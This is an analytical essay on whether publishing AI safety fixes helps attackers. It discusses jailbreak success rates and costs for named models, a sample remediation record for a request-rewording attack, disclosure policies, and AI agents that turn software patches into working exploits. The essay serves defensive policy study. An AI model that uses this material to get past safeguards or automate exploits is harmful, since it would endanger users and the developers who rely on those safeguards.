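# Does publishing verified defenses for AI models help attackers?

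## What a verified defense is and why publishing one might help attackers

A verified defense is a fix for a weakness in an AI model. Someone has tested the fix against a stated attack and recorded the share of attempts it blocks. Publishing one helps other developers whose models have the same weakness, but attackers can read it too, and a description of a fix usually reveals something about the weakness. The question is whether attackers gain enough from published defenses that developers should keep them private, or keep parts of them private for a while.

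Software companies have argued for decades about whether publishing a fix helps attackers, since a security patch reaches attackers as well as customers. People who write about AI have borrowed many of the companies' conclusions. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that this borrowing had gone too far. A software patch is often quick to write, removes the flaw completely and installs automatically over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe saw no reason to assume that AI misuse has remedies like that. They had text generators in mind, but most of the considerations they list also apply to published fixes.

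Closed Loop Security Labs (CLS Labs), a small company that tests AI models for weaknesses, has designed a standard entry for such fixes, which it calls a Certified Remediation Pattern. Its website shows one example, CRP-2026-0147. The attack in this entry rewords harmful requests and worked in 95% of attempts. The fix is a filter that blocked 88% of attempts and wrongly blocked 2% of harmless requests. Entries that link a known attack to a fix and give the affected models and test results are generally called remediation records.

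The example is not a finding. On the same page, the company's registry listed no certified patterns because the system for checking them was not yet running. It did list 14,471 raw breach records, which are records of successful attacks, and the company offered these to paying customers. That number matches the number of successes in a single campaign of 48,654 attempts that CLS Labs ran against one model. The company was therefore offering attack data before it offered any fixes. The example's format is still useful because it puts in separate fields the information that most announcements of a fix mix together.

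### Safeguards, jailbreaks and weights

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from misusing an AI model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they check who holds an account and review past use for suspicious patterns. Many also run a safety classifier, a separate AI system that blocks requests or answers it classifies as harmful. All of these safeguards fail sometimes, so developers use several together.

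A classifier has to separate the requests it blocks from those it allows, and some harmless requests near that boundary get blocked. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a deliberate "safety margin" in which classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic went further with biology, blocking almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, its general-release model, in June 2026. It accepted that this would frustrate legitimate biologists.

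A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some unlock one narrow behavior, while a "universal" jailbreak unlocks a whole class. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the research group FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,500 candidate jailbreaks on four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. With random search, they found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each for someone with their tools, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

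That spread is probably the best reason to publish defenses. According to Timm and colleagues, the weaker developers could prevent these failures with methods that other developers already use and have described publicly. The spread also shows that publishing a defense does not make other developers install it.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. Anyone can download, run and alter a model with open weights, but users can reach a model with closed weights only through the servers of its developer or a licensed host. The host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the developer of an open model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. All three models in the CLS Labs example have open weights.

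### The fields of a remediation record

| Field | Value in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Attack class | A label for one way of rewording a request |
| Reproduction rate | 0.95 of attempts |
| Models affected | Gemma 2 (9B), Llama 3.3 (70B) and Phi-4 (14B) |
| Type of defense | A distilled classifier, in the company's second tier of defenses |
| Verified block rate | 0.88 of attempts |
| False-positive rate | 0.02 of harmless requests |
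| Average delay | 23 milliseconds |
| Verification | 5 runs of the attack, 10 of the defense, with Llama 3.3 70B as judge |

The attack class is the field that looks most dangerous to publish. A defender can use it to put together test prompts of the same kind and try them on another model. An attacker can do exactly the same. Leaving the literal prompt out of the record protects less than one might expect: Timm and colleagues assumed that word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks would work poorly, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, and that the underlying idea is what carries over to new models. A class label names the idea. (In this instance the harm is small, since CLS Labs names the same technique openly in its research summary.)

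The reproduction rate is the share of attempts in which the attack worked before the fix. If the rate is 0.95, a defender knows the problem is urgent and can compare the rate with a test on a different model. An attacker learns that the technique is worth trying on systems without the fix, without having to test it first.

Defenders can use the list of affected models to check whether they are exposed, and attackers can use it to choose targets. A model's name alone is of limited use to either. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. To fix a flaw, developers need to know the model, the version, how the user reached it and where the user was, yet most of the forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text. The route to the model can matter a lot. In CLS Labs' own tests, attacks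 on Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 26.6% of the time on a dedicated server and never on a shared service where the host added its own filtering. It can also be unclear what a model's absence from the list means. On another page, CLS Labs prints the same record with only two models, under the heading "models tested". A missing model may be safe or may never have been tested, so defenders can't assume it is safe, and attackers have little to lose by trying it.

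The type of defense here is a distilled classifier, a small filter trained to imitate a larger system. Defenders learn what to build and that it adds 23 milliseconds to each request, but attackers also learn which layer they have to get past. Even the short label "distilled classifier" gives attackers some information, because Timm and colleagues regard filters that work on text alone as easier to get around than monitors that follow a model's internal signals. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term transferability for the general problem that someone who knows how a detection system works can sometimes use that knowledge to avoid it. Their example is Grover, a fake news generator that came with its own detector. After the Grover team used the detector to filter the generator's output, the remaining articles were harder to detect. But an attacker needs the detector itself to do this, so a short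 label is not enough.

### What the example's numbers mean

With a block rate of 0.88, a defender can expect the filter to stop 88 of every 100 attempts of this kind and should have other safeguards ready for the remaining 12. An attacker can infer from the same number that about one attempt in eight gets past the filter. Some of these attempts still fail, because the attack itself works only 95% of the time. If the two rates are independent, the attacker gets a harmful answer in 0.12 × 0.95 = 11.4% of attempts, or about one in nine.

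Attackers can also try again. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes the filter would be 1 − 0.88ⁿ, which is 47% for five attempts, 72% for ten and 92% for twenty. Real safeguards don't perform much better against skilled attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimates that skilled attackers succeed around half the time when they have ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, the safeguard would be stopping about 93% of single attempts.

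Independence is a strong assumption, and it can make the formula overstate or understate an attacker's chances. A classifier that blocks one wording will usually block it again, and a developer may close an account after a run of blocked requests, so simple repetition should succeed less often than the formula implies. But the 0.88 describes the attack as it stood before the fix. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defense, may succeed much more often than one time in eight, and the record contains no figure for that.

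The false-positive rate of 0.02 is high when attacks are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 uses this technique. In a million requests, the filter would stop 88 of the 100 attacks, but it would also stop about 20,000 harmless requests, or about 227 for every attack stopped. Operators therefore insist on very low false-positive rates, which reduces how many attacks their filters catch, as *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) notes. A defender needs the false-positive rate to decide whether the fix is worth installing, but an attacker can do little with it, except perhaps guess that a developer who already turns away one harmless request in fifty has little room to tighten the filter.

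The rates in the example cannot come from the trials it lists. Five runs of an attack can give a rate of 0.8 or 1.0 but not 0.95, and ten runs of a defense cannot give 0.88. These rates would still be impossible if the runs were repeated on each of the three models. Even genuine results from ten runs would be weak evidence, since a defense that blocks nine of ten attempts could have a true block rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

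The choice of judge also affects the result. CLS Labs had AI models from three companies score the same 86 breach records. Google's model confirmed 67.1% as real breaches, Meta's 43.0% and Anthropic's 41.9%. The judge in the example record is one of the models that the attack had fooled. Defenders need to know all this before they rely on a record. The number of trials and the choice of judge can be published with little risk because they are of almost no use to an attacker.

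### Four things that a developer can publish

Publishing a defense can mean disclosing that a flaw exists, how the attack works, how the fix works, or how well the fix did in tests. A developer can release some of these and keep the others private.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced a defense without publishing it in full. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to point out software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have withheld, and in one case the model wrote code to demonstrate an attack. The US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone for more than two weeks. When the controls ended, the company confirmed the flaw and described the attack in a single clause. It described the fix almost as briefly, as a new classifier trained to block the behavior in Amazon's report. The only test result it gave was that the classifier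 stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It admitted that the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, but didn't say by how much. Defenders elsewhere could learn from this that a targeted classifier can work, but they couldn't copy it because Anthropic released neither the prompts nor the classifier.

FAR.AI published a different selection. Timm and colleagues gave success counts for each model and named the general kinds of defense that help, but they removed operational details of the successful jailbreaks. The companies received a full version before publication, and governments and established researchers can request one. CLS Labs promises something similar for flaws that affect widely used models. Under its policy of coordinated disclosure, it tells the maker first and typically allows 90 days before publishing.

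The four kinds of information overlap, though. For example, "We trained a classifier to block X" describes the fix, but readers also learn from it that X used to work.

### The argument for holding fixes back

The worry about verified defenses can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. The fix reveals the weakness.
2. Attackers can use what they learn before everyone exposed to the attack has protection.
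3. Attackers would not have had the knowledge anyway.
4. Holding the fix back is feasible and costs less than it saves.

If all four hold for a given record, developers should keep the fix private, or at least the revealing parts of it. Otherwise, the case for withholding that record fails. The rest of the text tests all four against evidence from software security and AI models.

Whether a fix reveals the weakness depends on which of the four kinds of information the record contains. Attackers learn little from a test score alone but might learn a lot from a working copy of a classifier.

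The premise about timing comes from software, where a computer either has the patch or doesn't. Protection in AI is a matter of degree. Even if every operator installed the filter from the CLS Labs example, one attempt in eight would still get through, so the period in which attackers can use the knowledge might never end.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but could not have discovered it themselves. Sometimes attackers have hardly anything to gain. For example, Anthropic's tests of the Fable 5 flaw showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities without any jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks. It gives the lowest rating to any technique that takes attackers no further than their existing tools, regardless of its other properties.

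People most easily forget the premise about feasibility and cost, because secrecy harms developers who never learn what they missed. Longpre and colleagues found that organizations that receive reports of AI flaws rarely pass them on, even though some flaws affect many companies' models. The person who finds such a flaw has to report it to each company separately. If a rule kept fixes private too, any company the finder missed would get neither the warning nor the fix.

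## The case for full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and secrecy

Security researchers were arguing about this trade-off long before AI models had safeguards, and they hold three positions. Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw at once, whether or not a fix exists. Coordinated disclosure means the person who finds a flaw tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Secrecy means the finder and the maker keep the details private, with no date for publishing them, even after users have the fix. Some AI companies ask for this secrecy in their bounty programs, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks.

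People use the term "coordinated disclosure" loosely. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a Carnegie Mellon University group that handles reports of software flaws, distinguishes it from "responsible" disclosure in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* In "responsible" disclosure, the finder sets the timetable and expects the maker to adapt, while in coordinated disclosure the two negotiate it. Google's researchers have used "coordinated" for letting the maker alone pick the publication date. In the wider sense, all of these are coordinated disclosure as long as the maker hears first and publication follows.

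The usual objection to full disclosure is that it alerts attackers to a weakness before users have a fix. A verified defense provides a fix, so the objection applies only to people who haven't installed it yet, including the users of every other model with the same weakness. People still disagree about whether to publish the details with the fix, later, or never.

### The case for openness

An early argument for openness comes from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has a full description of it. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle. Users need to keep only the key secret, and because the key is a short piece of information, they can replace it quickly if it leaks. A secret design is much harder to replace, because everyone who uses the cipher has to switch to a new one.

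Kerckhoffs told designers to assume that the enemy knows the design. He didn't claim that publishing a design makes it secure or that hiding one is useless as an extra layer, and his principle doesn't imply that the owner of a system with known weaknesses should publish them. People still stretch the principle beyond cipher design. Shevlane and Dafoe report that Grover's developers defended the release of their fake news generator partly on the ground that "security through obscurity" is ineffective. A rule for designing ciphers can't settle whether that is true for a text generator.

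The closest thing a safety classifier has to a key is probably its weights, since an attacker who has them can try out wordings in private until one gets through. A developer could follow the spirit of the principle by publishing how it built a classifier and how well the classifier performs, while keeping the weights private. But weights are a poor match for a key, because retraining a classifier takes much longer than changing a key, and the new version may miss many of the same attacks.

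Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and longtime security writer, based his case for full disclosure on companies' incentives in a 2007 essay for *CSO* magazine. He argued that a flaw does a software company little harm as long as nobody hears about it, because the damage falls on users. In his account, companies ignored or threatened researchers who reported flaws privately, and dismissed flaws as theoretical when researchers announced them without details. Companies began to patch routinely only because researchers published full details, and private reports get results today because researchers can threaten to publish. He added that secrecy stops users from judging their own risk, while attackers find many flaws without any help. However, when Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, decided in July 2025 to name the affected product within a week of each report, Schneier wrote that he had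 "mixed feelings" (*Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier on Security, 2025).

Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 makes a newer version of the argument in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. Proof-of-concept code demonstrates a flaw, and it is about the most revealing thing a researcher can publish. McKee concedes that in December 2025 attackers used such code for a flaw called React2Shell to target more than 50 organizations within hours. But he argues that well-funded attackers write their own code anyway, and that without published code, defenders have nothing to test their detection systems against. Security companies can now also feed published code into AI models and get detection rules in seconds. McKee measures neither effect, and his employer has a stake in the answer because it maintains Metasploit, a widely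 used collection of attack code for security testing. His point about testing still applies to AI. A developer who wants to know whether a filter stops an attack needs examples of the attack, and has to reconstruct them if the published record omits them.

### Does publicity make vendors fix flaws?

Researchers can check Schneier's claim about incentives. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public source of flaw reports. Some vendors in the data had private warning of a flaw, and others learned of it when everyone else did. The study estimated how likely a vendor that had not yet released a patch was to release one at any given moment, and how that likelihood changed once the flaw was public.

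Disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance each day of patching a flaw the public doesn't know about. Half of such flaws would have a patch within about 69 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5%, half would have one within about 27 days.

Arora and colleagues also found that open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, and that vendors patched faster when the flaw was severe or the disclosure came from CERT/CC. A remediation record from a little-known testing company may therefore put less pressure on an AI developer than the headline estimate implies.

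A simple graph of the data on The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, seems to contradict the study because it shows publicly disclosed flaws going unpatched for longer than those that only the vendor knew about. This is probably because researchers were more inclined to report the worst flaws privately, and vendors deal with the worst flaws first. Arora and colleagues' model takes severity into account, so it is better evidence than the graph. Still, nobody assigned flaws to public or private disclosure at random, and the data come from 2001 to 2003, when most vendors' patching habits were very different.

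The study also measured only how fast vendors wrote patches, not how many attacks users suffered in the meantime. With a verified defense, one developer has already written the fix, so any pressure from publication would fall on the developers who have not adopted it. FAR.AI's leaderboard results suggest that this pressure has been weak so far.

### CERT/CC's route from report to advisory

CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of flaws since its founding in 1988. Since October 9, 2000, its policy has been to publish flaws 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists (CERT/CC, 2000).

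The process begins when a researcher reports a flaw to CERT/CC, whose staff try to verify it and decide whether to take the case. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time. If they accept, they contact the maker and plan an embargo, an agreement among those told early not to discuss the flaw publicly or release a fix before a set date. During the embargo, they help the maker develop and test a patch where needed. They also warn downstream companies, whose products contain the maker's code, and try to get them the patch privately before the public learns of the flaw.

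One or two weeks before the agreed date, the maker and the researcher receive a draft of the advisory to comment on. The flaw also gets a CVE number, the standard identifier for referring to it. On the day, CERT/CC and the maker publish advisories that describe the flaw and explain how to get the patch, and the researcher often publishes one too. If the maker never replies, CERT/CC sends a reminder, alerts the downstream companies and publishes anyway.

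A public warning without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until the remedy arrives. CERT/CC describes coordination as a way to reduce that advantage while someone is still fixing the flaw. But CERT/CC doesn't favor silence either. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that researchers who see no responsible way to publish often feel they have to go public to force the maker to act. On this view, a promise to publish later helps persuade researchers to wait.

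Longpre and colleagues found that AI developers have no coordinated disclosure route for most flaws that affect several companies' models. They would most need a way to share details with other developers. CERT/CC shares details early with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose own products are safe. A similar body for AI could pass a verified defense to every developer with a vulnerable model before publishing anything. Google's Project Zero, however, refuses by default to share its reports with third parties because, in its experience, sharing under embargo led to a higher risk of leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include (Google Project Zero, 2019).

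### Deadlines and why they are getting shorter

For over a decade, Project Zero's researchers let vendors choose when to make flaws public. Many fixes took more than six months, and vendors never fixed some flaws. The team then adopted a 90-day deadline. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, and the team had published the other 95 without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years.

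These numbers fit Schneier's argument, but they have no comparison group, and vendors also improved for other reasons in those years. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so some of the speed may have come from delaying fixes for other flaws.

From 2021, Project Zero waited 30 days after a patch came out before publishing details of the flaw, so that users had time to install the patch. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch released on day 47, with the details published on day 77. The team dropped this rule on November 13, 2026. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI models can work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that it is reasonable, if imperfect, to assume attackers need no time at all. A waiting period then gives users a "false sense of secrecy". AI also makes it more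 likely that someone else will find the same flaw during the embargo, so the team is cutting the deadline itself in steps.

Three days later, Anthropic shortened its own deadlines for software flaws it reports to other organizations. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company said that it is seeing separate parties find the same flaw more often, and that flaws no longer stay private for months.

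| Organization | Time from report to publication | Wait after a patch | Flaws already under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with room to negotiate | No fixed wait | Usually sooner than 45 days |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 | None; previously 30 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days; for reports from January 1, 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | 30 days under the new policy; previously 45 | 7 days |

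The column on waiting after a patch is the most relevant to verified defenses, and Project Zero and Anthropic disagree on it. Both think AI has made secrecy less effective. Project Zero concludes that it might as well publish details on schedule, whether the patch is a day old or a month old. Anthropic still withholds full technical details for 30 days so that users have time to install the patch. Neither policy covers jailbreaks, and Silvanovich's reasoning depends on attackers being able to study the patch. When a developer installs a new classifier on its own servers, attackers can't take it apart, but they can still send it requests and see which ones it blocks.

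Project Zero used to have another argument for publishing on schedule even when no patch existed. A typical report covers only one flaw in a chain, and turning it into a working attack took substantial research. Anyone who could do that research could usually have found another way to attack. AI has weakened this argument by making the research easier. Silvanovich accepts that delay still has some short-term benefits, so the deadline will fall gradually. Vendors had also warned the team that if it demanded a 30-day deadline immediately, some might conclude they could never meet it and stop trying.

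Even strict disclosure deadlines have exceptions for fundamental flaws. Google extended Project Zero's deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension went to Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, which stayed under embargo for 216 days. Anthropic likewise negotiates when a flaw is in critical infrastructure or a technical standard. It is unclear whether a jailbreak is more like an ordinary flaw or a fundamental one. A developer can add a filter in days, but the model's underlying tendency to answer the request may remain.

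### When hiding a defense works

The legal scholar Peter Swire made a careful case for secrecy in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He argued that whether hiding a defense helps depends mostly on how often attackers can try. A pit covered with leaves works very well against the first person to walk over it, but less well against the next if the first escaped and told others about it.

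Hiding a defense is most useful when attackers are new to it, get few attempts, learn little from each failure and rarely talk to each other. Secrecy also works better if the defender can change the defense between attacks, because what attackers learned is then out of date. An army that has laid land mines is in roughly this position. An attacker can't cross the field repeatedly to map it, and the army has little to gain from outsiders' advice on where to place the mines.

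Ordinary software is the opposite case. An attacker can buy a copy, attack it repeatedly at home and post the results for others to use. Outside programmers who can read the code also find and fix mistakes in it. Swire concluded that secrecy suits the military case and openness suits open-source software, but that many situations fall between the two.

AI safeguards fall in between, at a point that depends on who runs the model. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model and its filter can attack both privately, as often as they like, so hiding the filter's design protects little. The operator of a closed model sees every attempt and can close accounts and retrain its classifiers, which makes attacks harder and means that what attackers learn goes out of date sooner. However, people do share jailbreaks, and a failed request usually wastes only a few seconds of an attacker's time. Swire's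 model therefore supports secrecy about closed models' defenses somewhat, but much less than it supports secrecy about minefields.

Swire was writing about hiding a defense from attackers. A published remediation record also reaches defenders who have the same weakness and no fix. The military case has no real equivalent to these defenders, because an army doesn't usually have hundreds of allies whose minefields share the same flaw.

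### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe examined the question for AI after a dispute about GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. OpenAI called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics drew on computer security too. One of two students who had built their own version of GPT-2 objected that delays for software flaws often last only about a month, while OpenAI's had lasted several. Shevlane and Dafoe separated the effect of a publication into its parts to find out whether the comparison with computer security held.

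Shevlane and Dafoe ask what attackers would have known without the publication. Attackers may discover the same thing independently or hear it from each other. They may also read it in someone else's publication, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should not count this possibility. If every researcher assumes that someone else will publish soon, every publication looks harmless and everything gets published. They suggest that researchers instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That seems right for setting a policy on remediation records, but it is less convincing for a single record about a jailbreak already on public forums, because attackers can find the jailbreak there whatever the field decides.

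They also ask how well attackers can use what they read. Attackers have to come across the publication and understand it. Some publications contain everything an attack needs, while others are useful only to someone with a lot of money and additional skill. Knowing how to defend a model may or may not help someone attack it. The form of the publication also affects who benefits. Finished code mostly helps less capable attackers, while a new idea mostly helps skilled ones who had nearly reached it themselves.

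Publishing a defense may do little for large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers and might well have found it on their own. A warning is also redundant if there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology. It is much more useful if a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which ones attackers will find, which describes jailbreaks fairly well.

The remaining factors concern the fix. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people will work on a solution once they know about the problem, and whether an effective solution exists at all. There may be none if the weakness is part of how the system fundamentally works, if defenders can't detect the attack, or if the attack is strong enough to overwhelm any defense. They also ask how hard it is to spread the solution. A website's owner can change its code once for everybody, while other fixes require millions of people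 to act.

Software does well on most of these points, but other fields do not, and publication in those fields can help attackers a great deal while hardly helping defenders. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant replacing the locks building by building. Research on how to make a virus does little for defenders if nobody can develop a vaccine. Plans for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

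Shevlane and Dafoe expected much of AI misuse to look more like the master keys, because it exploits the way people live. They cited criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. Nobody can patch people's habit of recognizing each other by voice. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it could require monitoring calls and could flag real ones by mistake. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant share of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not count other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress.

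Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason applies less to verified defenses than to the research they had in mind. A record of a fix contains at least a partial solution, usually a change to a computer system, such as a filter, rather than to people's behavior. They also suggest that researchers can tilt a release toward defense by preparing defensive tools and giving those priority for publication. But unlike most software patches, the fix in an AI record is incomplete, and other developers may need months to adapt it to their own models. The framework rules out assuming that a published fix favors defenders just because published patches usually do.

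In July 2026, while explaining why its Fable 5 model may still help people look for software flaws, Anthropic restated the traditional view that responsible disclosure of such flaws helps defenders more than it helps attackers. It noted that the US government has long agreed. By contrast, the same post's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives a higher score to techniques that attackers can easily get hold of. Ease of access is one of four factors that raise the score. A jailbreak that is already public gets the maximum on that factor, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero.

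## How a software patch reveals the flaw it fixes

The first premise of the argument for secrecy is that a fix reveals the weakness. The best evidence on this comes from software, because attackers have been studying patches to find the flaws they fix for about two decades, and researchers have measured how well this works.

Anyone who has a program from before and after a patch can compare the two versions to infer which flaw the patch fixes, a technique called patch diffing. With open-source software, the changed lines are public, usually with a short note from the programmer about them. Other software ships only as machine code, which people can't easily read, but researchers have tools that translate both versions into basic instructions and list the ones that differ.

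### What the changed lines give away

Suppose a program asks for a username and has room in memory for 20 characters. The programmer forgot to check the length, so a longer name spills into memory that the program needs for something else. The patch adds one line that rejects any name longer than 20 characters.

Someone who compares the two versions finds the changed line among what may be millions of others and learns where the mistake was. Since the new version rejects names longer than 20 characters, the old version probably does something wrong with them. Before the patch, an attacker would have had to search the whole program without knowing whether it had a flaw.

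The line doesn't show whether a long name would only crash the program or could let an attacker take control, which usually requires much more work. It also doesn't show whether other parts of the program would shorten or reject the name before it gets that far. The programmer could also have fixed the mistake by making room for the longest name anyone can enter. Comparing the old and new versions would still show where the change was, but the patch would contain no rule separating harmless names from harmful ones. How much a patch reveals therefore depends partly on how the programmer wrote it.

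### The first automatic exploits

People used to do this analysis by hand. In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that a computer could do much of it. For each of five Microsoft programs with serious flaws, they gave their system the versions from before and after the patch. The system looked for newly added checks, like the one on the username, and worked out inputs that would fail them.

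The system produced an exploit, an input that takes advantage of the flaw, for all five programs. This usually took a few minutes, and the fastest took less than 30 seconds. For three of the flaws, the researchers knew of no public exploit. The system also worked on patches that changed a lot of code. One patch altered 21 functions (named blocks of code) and added five more, and the system would have tried the relevant check third.

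Speed mattered because patches didn't reach everyone at once. It took about 24 hours for 80% of the computers using Windows Update to check for a new patch. Brumley and colleagues concluded that anyone who has received a patch "should be considered armed with an exploit".

The system worked only on patches that add a check, so it couldn't have handled the larger username field. The researchers tried three techniques, and the best of them worked on four of the five programs. They counted any input that made a program behave unsafely as an exploit. Most of their exploits initially only crashed or froze the program, although one gave access to protected files.

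*Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a blog post by the security company Errata Security, called the paper "a bit overstated" because a fully working exploit takes many steps and the system automated one of them, in certain cases. That is a fair criticism of the word "exploit", but it hardly affects the first premise, since the patch contained enough information to trigger the flaw in all five cases.

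Brumley and colleagues suggested three ways to reduce the danger. A company could hide the important change among many meaningless ones, though it would be hard to know how many were enough to defeat a better comparison tool. It could also send everyone an encrypted patch and release the short key later, so that all users could install the patch at the same time. But users would have to wait to install a fix they already had, and computers that were offline would miss the key. Or it could distribute patches faster, perhaps by having users' computers pass them to each other.

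### What AI models can do with a patch

Language models don't need a patch to have a particular form. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on devices from cloud servers to phones. They collected 100 patches for flaws that other researchers had already shown to be exploitable. They gave an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max one patch at a time and asked it to write a program that crashed the unpatched kernel. The agent could read the kernel's code and experiment on a virtual machine, but had no internet access.

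The agent reproduced 56 of the 100 flaws in its first run and 52 in a second. Repeated attempts brought the total to 64 different flaws. In the first run, an attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average, or about $7 per reproduced flaw when failures are included.

Some of these flaws had public write-ups that the model could have seen in training. Pu and colleagues therefore compared flaws patched before and after the model's training data ended. The success rate was 59% for the earlier flaws and 52% for the later ones. That difference could be due to chance, so memory probably explains little of the result. Flaws that depend on the exact timing of events were much harder, with a success rate of 29%, compared with 64% for the rest.

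The programmers' notes also made some difference. The agent succeeded in six of eight cases when the note described how to trigger the flaw, 44 of 79 when it acknowledged a problem without giving steps, and six of 13 when it didn't mention a problem. The first and last groups are too small for precise rates, but the comparison is useful for remediation records because the explanation is the easiest part of a fix to leave out. Vaguer notes may have hindered the agent somewhat, but it could still work from the changed code in nearly half the cases where the note didn't mention a problem.

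Turning a crash into an attack takes further work, and success rates are lower on tests that require a complete exploit. ExploitGym, a benchmark from several universities and a research institute, has 898 tasks built from real flaws in popular software. In each task, the model receives a reported flaw and must turn it into a concrete exploit. The programmer Simon Willison relays the results in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, and GPT-5.4 solved 54. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, according to an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. If so, the best model solved roughly 25–29% of the possible ones.

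*FORGE* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for both attack and defense, summarizes several earlier tests with very different results. Agents using GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 flaws when given the public descriptions, but the best system in a test of 40 critical flaws in web applications succeeded only 13% of the time. A third system succeeded on 77% of a selected set of flaws in JavaScript packages. These rates depend so much on the choice of flaws and the definition of success that no single percentage describes what AI can do with a patch.

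| Test | What the system received | What it had to produce | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brumley and colleagues | Program before and after the patch | Input that causes unsafe behavior | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-4 agents, in *FORGE* | Public description of the flaw | Exploit | 87% of 15 |
| Pu and colleagues | Patch and kernel code | Kernel crash | 56 of 100 |
| ExploitGym, best model | Reported flaw | Complete exploit | 157 of 898 |

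Turning a complete laboratory exploit into a real attack also takes more work. Pu and colleagues ran their kernels with a detector that reports memory errors immediately, and supplied a vulnerable machine for each test. A real attacker has to find machines that still have the flaw, deal with different configurations and get past other defenses.

### Attackers who start from the patch

In November 2026, Google's threat researchers reported that an attacker had automated those later steps as well. They had found a tool called exploit_agent on an attacker's server that was exposed to the internet. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tool monitored popular web applications for security updates and compared the code before and after each patch to identify the flaw. It then wrote and launched an exploit, with no person involved at any step.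 *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the tool had been used against real targets.

The techniques were old, as Application Security Standards notes in *Google Finds AI Exploit Framework, Urges Faster Security Response*, but they had become faster and less dependent on skilled people. The reduced need for skill matters for Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that publication mostly helps attackers who can apply a finding but couldn't have made it themselves. If a tool can analyze the patch and write the exploit, many more people belong to that group.

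State-backed attackers use AI for similar work. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026) describes a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check exploits for them. Google judged that the group could not practically have built such a large collection of exploits without AI.

A campaign against PaperCut, a program for managing printers, is documented in much more detail. PaperCut published a security advisory on August 27, 2026. GreyNoise, which runs a network of sensors to observe attackers, tracked one attacker from August 31. The attacker downloaded the advisory and the versions of PaperCut from before and after the patch, and AI agents compared them a little over an hour later. The attacker was running code on a real victim's server just under four hours after starting.

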